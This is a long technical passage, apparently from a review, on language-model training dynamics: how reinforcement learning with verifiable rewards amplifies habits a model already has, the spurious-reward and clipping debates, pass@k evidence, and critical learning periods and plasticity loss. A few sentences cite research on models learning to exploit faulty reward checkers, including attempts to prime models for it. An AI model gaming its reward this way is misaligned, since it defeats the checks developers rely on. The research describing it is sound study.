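### Stages in language-model training

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and many snapshots saved during training. They generated nonsense text by drawing each token according to either its overall frequency or how often it follows the token before it. Frequencies of single tokens and pairs are examples of *n*-gram statistics. The researchers proved that these statistics correspond mathematically to the averages and correlations in the image experiments, so both sets of experiments test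 the same hypothesis.

The models' loss on the nonsense text reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The low point came earlier for text based on single-token frequencies than for text based on pair frequencies. The first fall and rise resemble the image results. Belrose and colleagues think the second fall occurs because the models learn to detect a text's statistics as they process it. At about that stage of training, the largest model began to predict later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, but this evidence is only correlational. The random seed made very little difference to the loss curves.

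Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found the same progression in a wider range of models. They examined over 1,400 snapshots of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models. In all three architectures, the predictions first followed the frequencies of single words too closely, then those of progressively longer sequences. Word frequency, *n*-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level predictions, though a good fit doesn't prove that the models compute these quantities. Since the architectures differ so much, the stages probably come from what the models share, such as the structure of English and gradient-based training to predict the next token.

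This habit directly lowers the prediction loss, so it is not a by-product. But using the whole context would lower the loss further, so explaining why the model learns the simpler habit first also requires looking at the training dynamics.

Repetition is a better example of a habit that the loss did not favour. Transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks often make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that the models tend to repeat tokens during this plateau. Their hidden vectors for different tokens are also nearly parallel at that stage, which would explain the repetition, since similar vectors lead to similar predictions. Changing attention directly altered both the length of the plateau and the amount of repetition, so slow learning in the attention layers is at least part of the cause.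 Gopalani and Hu also observed repetition and near-parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, but they intervened mainly on small models, so the cause in the larger ones is less certain.

### Suppressing an early habit

A habit that appears early may help a model learn something else later, or it may only happen to come first. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, which learns by predicting words hidden from a sentence. During an abrupt fall in the loss, some of BERT's attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, BERT became much better at BLiMP, a test of whether a model can tell which of two similar sentences is grammatical.

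To change when this specialisation developed, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses the specialised heads and a negative λ encourages them. The table gives averages over three seeds. Lower loss is better, and random guessing scores 50% on BLiMP.

| Specialised heads | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
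|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

Permanently suppressing the early structure made the models worse at grammar, which is good evidence that the structure contributes to the later ability. Comparing finished models would not have revealed this, because across 25 ordinary BERT models trained from different seeds, those with more specialised heads were no better at grammar.

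Chen and colleagues go further and call the specialised heads necessary for handling complex grammar. That seems too strong, since the suppressed models still scored well above chance. Penalising attention between grammatically related words may also have unintentionally discouraged attention to nearby words in general, because related words are often next to each other.

When the penalty suppressed the specialised heads, the models made a different sudden improvement after about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues link to the use of more distant words. If they lifted the penalty well before this improvement, the specialised heads appeared sooner than usual, but if they lifted it well after, the usual sudden specialisation never happened. Lifting it midway through the improvement produced the worst models. The two strategies therefore seem to compete, and the one that develops first can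 block the other.

Brief suppression had only a small benefit. The researchers chose the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, which biases the comparison in its favour, and its advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. Its predictions still differed from those of ordinary models more than ordinary models with different seeds differed from one another. An early change can therefore have a lasting effect on behaviour without a measurable difference in quality.

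### When simple patterns do not come first

Whether networks learn simple things first depends partly on what "simple" means. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* points out that researchers use several definitions that are not equivalent. Frequency, agreement with a linear classifier and *n*-gram length are all reasonable measures, but evidence that networks learn simple things first by one measure is not necessarily evidence that they do so by the others.

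The BERT experiments contain two exceptions. First, the complexity of the models' internal vectors, measured by how many dimensions they effectively occupy, fell for most of training and rose only in the short period between the appearance of the specialised heads and the improvement in grammar. Second, when Chen and colleagues suppressed the heads, the models learned to use long stretches of context first and then progressively shorter ones, the reverse of the usual order for language models.

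The shape of the data can also make complex patterns easier to learn. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies more readily when the inputs lie along a complicated curve. For example, if a path winds back and forth between two regions, a function that alternates rapidly along the path may need only one value in each region.

More training data can change which pattern a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the training labels as briefly as possible. The full description consists of a rule and the information needed to correct the rule's errors. Suppose a simple shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a more complex rule takes 600 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The complex rule needs 500 more bits at the start but saves 0.4 bits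 per example, so it gives the shorter full description once there are more than 1,250 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. This result concerns the size of the data set, not the order of learning within one training run.

The order of learning also depends on the training algorithm. Muon, a newer alternative to ordinary gradient descent, evens out the sizes of the updates in different directions, so a strong mode no longer grows faster than a weak one. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified model with uncorrelated inputs, Muon learns the modes in parallel when every step uses the whole training set.

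In the canary and salmon example, both modes would then grow at the same speed until the weaker one was complete. The salmon's score for flying, *a*₁/6 − *a*₂/2, would fall to about −0.33 before returning to zero, so the network would still make a temporary error, but in the opposite direction.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) cites studies in which learning patterns more evenly helped with imbalanced data, where gradient descent is slow to learn the rarer patterns. It describes the loss of simplicity bias as a trade-off, because a network that learns everything at once may also learn things that do not generalise.

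People usually train on small batches of examples, and the random variation between batches makes Muon's updates less even. *From Parallel to Sequential* finds that this noise brings back the tendency to learn strong modes first, along with the influence of the starting weights. Batch size can therefore change which temporary behaviours a network shows during training, even when the data, architecture and loss are the same.

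## How reward acts on habits a language model already has

A base model begins reinforcement learning with many habits it learned by predicting text. It may check its own answers, write a calculation as code, or say "wait" and start again. How quickly reward makes a habit more common depends on both how well the habit works and how common it already is.

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models in mathematics and programming. The model writes several responses to a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

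### How fast a habit grows

Suppose a model always answers a question using one of several habits. Habit *i* has an adjustable score θ_*i*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π_*i* = *e*^(θ_*i*) / Σ_*j* *e*^(θ_*j*)

If habit *i* earns an average reward of *r*_*i*, the model's overall average is *r̄* = Σ_*j* π_*j* *r*_*j*. Raising θ_*i* increases π_*i* at a rate of π_*i*(1 − π_*i*) and lowers every other π_*j* at a rate of π_*i*π_*j*. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

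∂*r̄*/∂θ_*i* = π_*i*(*r*_*i* − *r̄*)

Gradient training therefore raises the score of any habit that earns more reward than average, by an amount proportional to how often the model already uses it.

A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the scores. This removes the factor π_*i*, so each score grows at the rate *r*_*i* − *r̄*. The probabilities then follow

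dπ_*i*/d*t* = π_*i*(*r*_*i* − *r̄*)

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this equation and points out that it is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In a biological population, π_*i* is the share of individuals of type *i* and *r*_*i* is their fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already used the connection to design a training rule for neural networks.

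For training in separate steps, *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the corresponding rule. Each step multiplies π_*i*, the probability of habit *i*, by *e*^(η(*r*_*i* − *r̄*)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A habit with a probability of zero therefore stays at zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can give a probability so small that the habit never appears in training.

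For example, the table shows how the percentage shares of three habits change under the replicator equation when their starting probabilities are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001.

| Habit | Reward | *t* = 0 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 10 | *t* = 15 | *t* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 90 | 84 | 68 | 29 | 4 |
| B | 0.6 | 9.9 | 15 | 20 | 14 | 3 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 57 | 93 |

The ratio of C to A starts at 1/900 and grows as *e*^(0.5*t*) because their rewards differ by 0.5, so C overtakes A at *t* = ln(900)/0.5 ≈ 13.6. B doubles its share and then nearly disappears, although its reward never changes. Its decline starts at about *t* = 10.8, when the growth of C pushes the average reward above 0.6.

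The ordinary gradient puts rare habits at a much greater disadvantage. The average reward at the start is 0.51, so C's reward is 0.49 above average and B's is only 0.09 above. But multiplying these differences by the habits' probabilities gives about 0.0005 for C and 0.009 for B. B's score therefore rises 18 times faster, and C at first becomes less likely relative to B, even though C has the higher reward.

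These calculations also assume that every habit's average reward is known, whereas real training has to estimate it from samples. The probability that 1,000 responses contain no example of C is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. In that case the training data contain no information about C's reward, however high it is.

This limits bad habits too. Some checking programs make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, but *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model cannot do this if it is too weak to produce a response that triggers the mistake.

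GRPO, the algorithm in many of the experiments below, estimates the average reward from a small group of responses to the same question. If the group's rewards are *R*₁ to *R*_*G*, response *i* gets the advantage

*A*_*i* = (*R*_*i* − mean) / (standard deviation)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If every response in the group is wrong, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time produces no correct answer in 85% of groups of eight responses.

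A language model is more complicated than a set of three competing habits. One response can combine several habits, and because the same weights produce every response, rewarding a habit on one question changes its probability on others. The equation is more reliable for predicting whether training will make a habit more or less likely than for predicting how long the change will take.

### Reasoning habits in base models

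DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1-Zero became well known for an "aha moment" during training, when it began to reflect on its own reasoning much more often. Many people took this reflection to be a skill that reward had created.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions. They counted self-reflections by searching for keywords and checking the results with another language model. The base model already produced a fair number, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" in an answer about Pascal's triangle. Nearly all the other base models they examined did something similar.

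Reinforcement learning made self-reflection more frequent in R1-Zero. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found that responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate, so the increase alone is not evidence that self-reflection helps.

R1-Zero's responses also grew longer during training, which researchers often interpret as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute part of this growth to the training algorithm, GRPO. It divides each response's contribution to the training update by the response's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This encourages longer wrong answers even though the reward takes no account of length. When they removed that division, along with the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped getting longer and longer.

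Other researchers have reached different conclusions about reflection. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the origin of the word "wait" in reasoning models, lists several studies that found reflection or self-correction in base models. It also cites a report that self-verification emerges during reinforcement learning in a model with around a trillion weights, but points out that the report doesn't say how often the base model already verified its own work. Without that rate, one can't tell whether the habit is new or only became more common.

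### Giving a model the habit first

If reward mainly amplifies existing habits, a model without useful habits should improve less, and adding them should help. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

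Two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores and received the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer and more accurate responses. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses:

- Verification: checking intermediate results.
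- Backtracking: abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into steps.
- Backward chaining: working backwards from the target.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen used all four habits more often than Llama did. It also used them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so size alone does not produce them.

This comparison can't show that the habits caused the improvement, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. The researchers therefore primed Llama before reinforcement learning by training it to imitate example solutions. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the examples to display chosen combinations of the habits. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen had.

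Two control conditions tested whether longer responses alone were enough. In one, the examples left the reasoning blank, and in the other, they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Llama still finished at only about 30% to 35%. In another version, all the example solutions showed the right habits but reached wrong answers. Llama did as well after these as after correct ones, so it could not have been relying on answers learned from the examples.

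This is strong evidence that habits present at the start can determine how much a model gains from reward. But it covers only one game and two small models, and the examples may have taught Llama something besides the named habits, such as a convenient way to lay out a search. Gandhi and colleagues also matched Qwen's improvement without Countdown examples, by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages that they had selected and processed to emphasise the four habits.

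When the examples contained all four habits, training with reward increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of the other two, that habit survived. Habit B in the example above similarly rose or fell depending on its competitors, although real reasoning habits compete less directly because they can occur together.

Priming does not always make a behaviour learnable. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to exploit a faulty reward even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

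### Rewards without information

Random rewards are a different test of amplification because they give every habit the same average reward. This makes *r*_*i* − *r̄* = 0 for every habit, so the equation predicts no change on average. It therefore can't explain why some Qwen models improved under random rewards.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

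| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average, so random rewards reinforce some responses and penalise others regardless of whether they are correct. If most of the reinforced responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones, and the two effects should cancel out. A majority of correct responses therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the random-reward result.

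Shao and colleagues instead point to a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then predicts its output, although it has no way of running it. The untrained model did this in 65% of its answers. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, which would account for roughly half of the observed gain. This estimate is rough because the model may use code on easier questions. When the researchers made the model begin every response with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. This is better evidence that code helps, because the researchers changed the habit directly.

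The same instruction lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers before training but was much more accurate without it. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushed this model away from code, and 94% of its improvement came from questions where it switched from code to words.

Code reasoning does not explain all of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses that had the right format and contained no Python, the gain from format rewards disappeared. But rewarding only wrong answers without Python still raised the MATH-500 score as much as rewarding all wrong answers did. They suggest that the model's other habits also helped, such as repeating itself less.

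In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks, even though it almost never wrote code before or after training. Such rewards may work when a model already has good habits for a task, even if writing code is not one of them.

### How random rewards could favour a common habit

Shao and colleagues trace the growth of code reasoning to a safety feature of GRPO called clipping, which prevents a single batch of responses from changing the model too much. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio ρ between its current probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. It then maximises

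min[ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*]

where *A* is the response's advantage and clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. A common choice is ε = 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases.

Random rewards push each token's probability up about as often as down. If a token starts at 0.1, clipping can block upward pushes above 0.12 and downward pushes below 0.08. If it starts at 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only block downward pushes, below 0.72. Over many updates, this could make already likely tokens even more likely.

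To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. One switched it off, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update for each set of responses, which kept the ratios from reaching a limit. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably increased code reasoning or accuracy. Runs varied greatly, and some improved by chance.

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, but their 2026 revision presents clipping as the main explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes this, reporting that clipping under random rewards made the models' outputs less varied but that this was not enough to improve performance. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival account in which the model's strength matters more, because the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful signal. The question remains open,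 partly because the experiments use different models, prompts and clipping settings.

### Memorised questions and weak baselines

The habit that random rewards amplify might also be recall. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that, given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of many problems and answer 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen answered only 2.0% correctly. Its pretraining data very probably included many of the MATH-500 problems.

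The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that memorised answers explain the gains on MATH-500.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the new problems are also a different kind of task. They ask for the exact value of long numerical expressions, whereas MATH-500 covers many kinds of mathematics and gives a model more ways to change its approach. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it was not just reciting answers. But it stopped using code when they retold a problem as a different story, which suggests that familiar wording triggers the habit.

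The paper's own results on other tests fit either explanation. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had understated how well the models could do before training. So better prompts or settings might have produced much of the improvement without any training.

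Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 depended heavily on the prompt. It scored 0% with the format designed for R1-Zero, 50.6% with Qwen's own format and 69.0% with no special format. The model in *Spurious Rewards* started at 49.4% and reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, only 1.8 points more than the untrained model scored with no special format. Correct rewards took it to 78.5%, a gain that is harder to attribute to prompt format alone.

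Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models with better prompts, which might have raised those models' scores too. Their criticism suggests that random rewards mostly made Qwen use an ability that a different prompt would also have brought out. It doesn't show that the rewards had no effect.

### Measuring what a model can do

If a prompt can bring out an ability, the model's score on its first try is a poor measure of what it could do before training. Researchers therefore often use pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

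pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@*k*. Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, rises from 21% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

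In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

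With enough attempts, a model might guess the right answer without reasoning correctly. To check, the researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution must pass a series of tests.

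Yue and colleagues conclude that reward made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways of reasoning. The base model could also solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. In an analysis of only two problems, the trained model's responses were also quite probable under the base model. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its own base model at every *k* (the number of attempts per problem), which suggests that new patterns are easier to copy than to discover through reward.

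### Whether reward can create abilities

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised pass@*k* by 10 to 30 points, and takes this as strong evidence that training does more than reorder responses. Yue and colleagues tested some of SimpleRL-Zoo's released models and found that their advantage over the base models disappeared at large *k*, so the two papers may disagree mainly about how many attempts should count. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. Longer training would give a rare habit more chances to appear and more time to grow.

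More recent work has followed individual problems, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) selected problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable during training, but as training continued, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. When the researchers trained only on problems from the hardest group, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

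A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. With a success rate of one in 1,000, it would have a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 256. Some problems would therefore seem to become solvable even if the model had not changed. The rise in overall pass@256 is stronger evidence of improvement, because selecting problems that the base model had failed cannot explain it.

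*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies how models lose correct solutions during RLVR. It argues that ordinary RLVR treats three different tasks as one: preserving rare correct solutions, strengthening common ones and discovering new ones. A method designed to preserve the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally did better than ordinary training, mostly because the trained model could still solve more of those problems.

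In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small OLMo model through 13 snapshots of reinforcement learning. Its score on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on the first attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They say this proves the model already had the knowledge. The starting score of 94.5% supports them for most problems, but the share of problems the model never solved in 256 attempts fell from 5.5% to 3.1%. That drop could reflect either a new ability or a small increase in very low success rates.

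Their evidence from inside the model is more informative. They planted errors in worked solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal values. The classifiers performed about equally well at every snapshot, so training did not seem to give the model a clearer representation of mistakes.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no detectable connection with reasoning in the first few snapshots of reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. The paper describes them as reasoning behaviours that training seems to build from scratch. But a feature can exist before researchers can detect its connection with reasoning, so these 13 may have started as weak or unused parts of the base model.

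Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements to single steps compound over a long solution. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 60% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is still below 1%. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.9^20, or about 12%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, although it could already do each step some of the time.

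*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues in which models may have learned to combine skills from pretraining through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It describes the evidence that models learn completely new skills this way as unclear. It also cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already gives reasonable probability to good responses.

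An outside source can supply reasoning patterns that the base model rarely or never produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, then uses a teacher's guidance to introduce new reasoning patterns and strengthens them with reward. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. As in the Countdown experiments, reward strengthened patterns that another source had already introduced.

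## Why early behaviours last, fade or get overwritten

Reward can strengthen an early behaviour only if the behaviour lasts until the reward arrives. Some early behaviours persist long after the conditions that produced them end, while others disappear even though nothing in the loss opposes them. Whether a behaviour lasts depends partly on when it formed and on whether the network can still change.

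### Agents that cannot use their later experience

An agent's policy determines what data it collects, so a bad early habit could do lasting harm by leading the agent to collect uninformative data and learn little from them. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studied how much damage early experience can do.

In one extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run using the SAC algorithm. SAC stores the agent's experience in a memory called a replay buffer and normally makes one training update per step the agent takes. One agent collected just 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, it had still not recovered.

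Nobody would train a real agent that way, but an agent trained with a milder version, nine updates per step, also performed poorly. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh random weights, the new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. At least in this task, the failing agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its network could not learn from them.

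As a remedy, the researchers regularly replaced the weights in the network's last layers with new random ones, while keeping the replay buffer. With SAC, they replaced the weights in the whole network. In two sets of simulated-robot tasks, this raised the average score of the middle half of runs from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for an algorithm that learns from images. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and made little difference in tasks where the agent already succeeded.

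Resets also worked when the new weights came from the same random seed, so their benefit did not come from replacing unlucky initial weights. In one task with rare rewards, an agent without resets reached the goal and earned reward in about 2% of its trials, but its network could not learn from these successes. An agent with resets learned a nearly optimal policy.

### When early training settles the outcome

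Early training can also have lasting effects on an image classifier, which does not collect its own data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred a network's training photographs at the start of training by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it on clear photographs for 160 epochs (passes through the training set), the same number as a network that had never seen blurred ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network had up to three times the other network's error.

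To find the most sensitive period, the researchers blurred the photographs for 40 epochs at different points in training. Blurring did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was improving quickly, and little or none once its performance had levelled off. Temporarily turning the photographs upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting damage. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because the network learns from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail, but learns nothing about real photographs from noise.

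They also measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on its weights, using a quantity called the Fisher information:

tr(*F*) = average of |∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)|²

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the network gives to label *y* for image *x*, and the average is over the training images and the labels the network would predict for them. tr(*F*) is large when a small change in the weights would greatly alter the predictions. It rose sharply early in training and then fell, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve.

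In a normal network, the middle layers had the most influence on the predictions. Blurring shifted this influence to the top layer. The influence moved back if the researchers removed the blur early, but hardly changed if they removed it late. This evidence is only correlational, since they did not manipulate the Fisher information directly. The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, which rules out the simpler explanation that the learning rate had become too small for the network to recover.

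Early training can settle the outcome even when nobody disturbs the data. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image network for *k* steps and made two copies. They then finished training each copy on the same data, but in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. Finally, they mixed the two sets of trained weights:

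*W*_α = α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from one trained network to the other. If the error stays flat along that line, both copies have reached the same low-error region. Frankle and colleagues counted a network as stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

A small network for recognising handwritten digits was stable from the start. When larger networks were copied at the start, their mixtures did no better than random guessing. But two networks for small photographs became stable after only 1.5% and 3% of training, and two for ImageNet, a much larger collection, after 16% and 20%. Copies made later have less time to move apart, so the researchers also trained some late copies for the full number of steps and got the same results.

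In the larger networks, it therefore takes both the starting weights and the first part of training to determine which region training reaches. A pruning experiment supports this. Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from a trained network, returned the rest to their starting values and trained again. The pruned digit network reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the full one, but a larger pruned network fell 3.2 points short of its full version. It could match the full version if the remaining weights went back to their values from early in training instead.

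Which units perform a task may also be settled early. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a formula for how the units of a small ReLU network divide a task. The formula's error was 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.17 to 0.30 for assuming equal shares, and the paper takes this as a sign that the division happens early.

However, two networks in the same low-error region can behave differently. Frankle and colleagues measured errors on ordinary images, and networks that score similarly on ordinary inputs can still differ widely where the training data don't determine the answer, as the 100 copies of BERT did.

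### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart a new pair of image types, such as cats and houses. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy meant the networks were getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they typically did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones.

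One likely cause of lost plasticity is that units stop responding to their inputs. When the weighted sum of a ReLU unit's inputs is negative, the unit outputs zero, and small changes to its weights have no effect. If the sum is negative for every training example, gradient descent cannot change the unit's weights, and the unit stays inactive unless earlier layers change its inputs. In the networks that had lost plasticity, many units had become inactive and the others increasingly duplicated one another.

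Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. An older method, L2 regularisation, adds λ∑*w*² to the loss, which changes the update for each weight to

*w* ← (1 − 2ηλ)*w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

L2 regularisation shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and with it the image networks went on improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The popular Adam optimiser made the loss of plasticity worse.

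Reinforcement learners can lose plasticity even in an unchanging environment, because changes in their own behaviour change the data they receive. A simulated ant learned to walk for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed every trial. So a network that can no longer learn does not necessarily keep the good behaviour it has learned. L2 regularisation reduced the damage, but kept the weights so small that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation with slight L2 regularisation worked better.

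These findings have also changed how researchers explain the primacy bias. Nikishin and colleagues attributed it to overfitting to early data, but the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a shift towards measurable causes such as inactive units and growing weights. A systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, so Dohare and colleagues did not test them, and their results do not show how soon such models would lose plasticity.

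### Passing a trait through unrelated data

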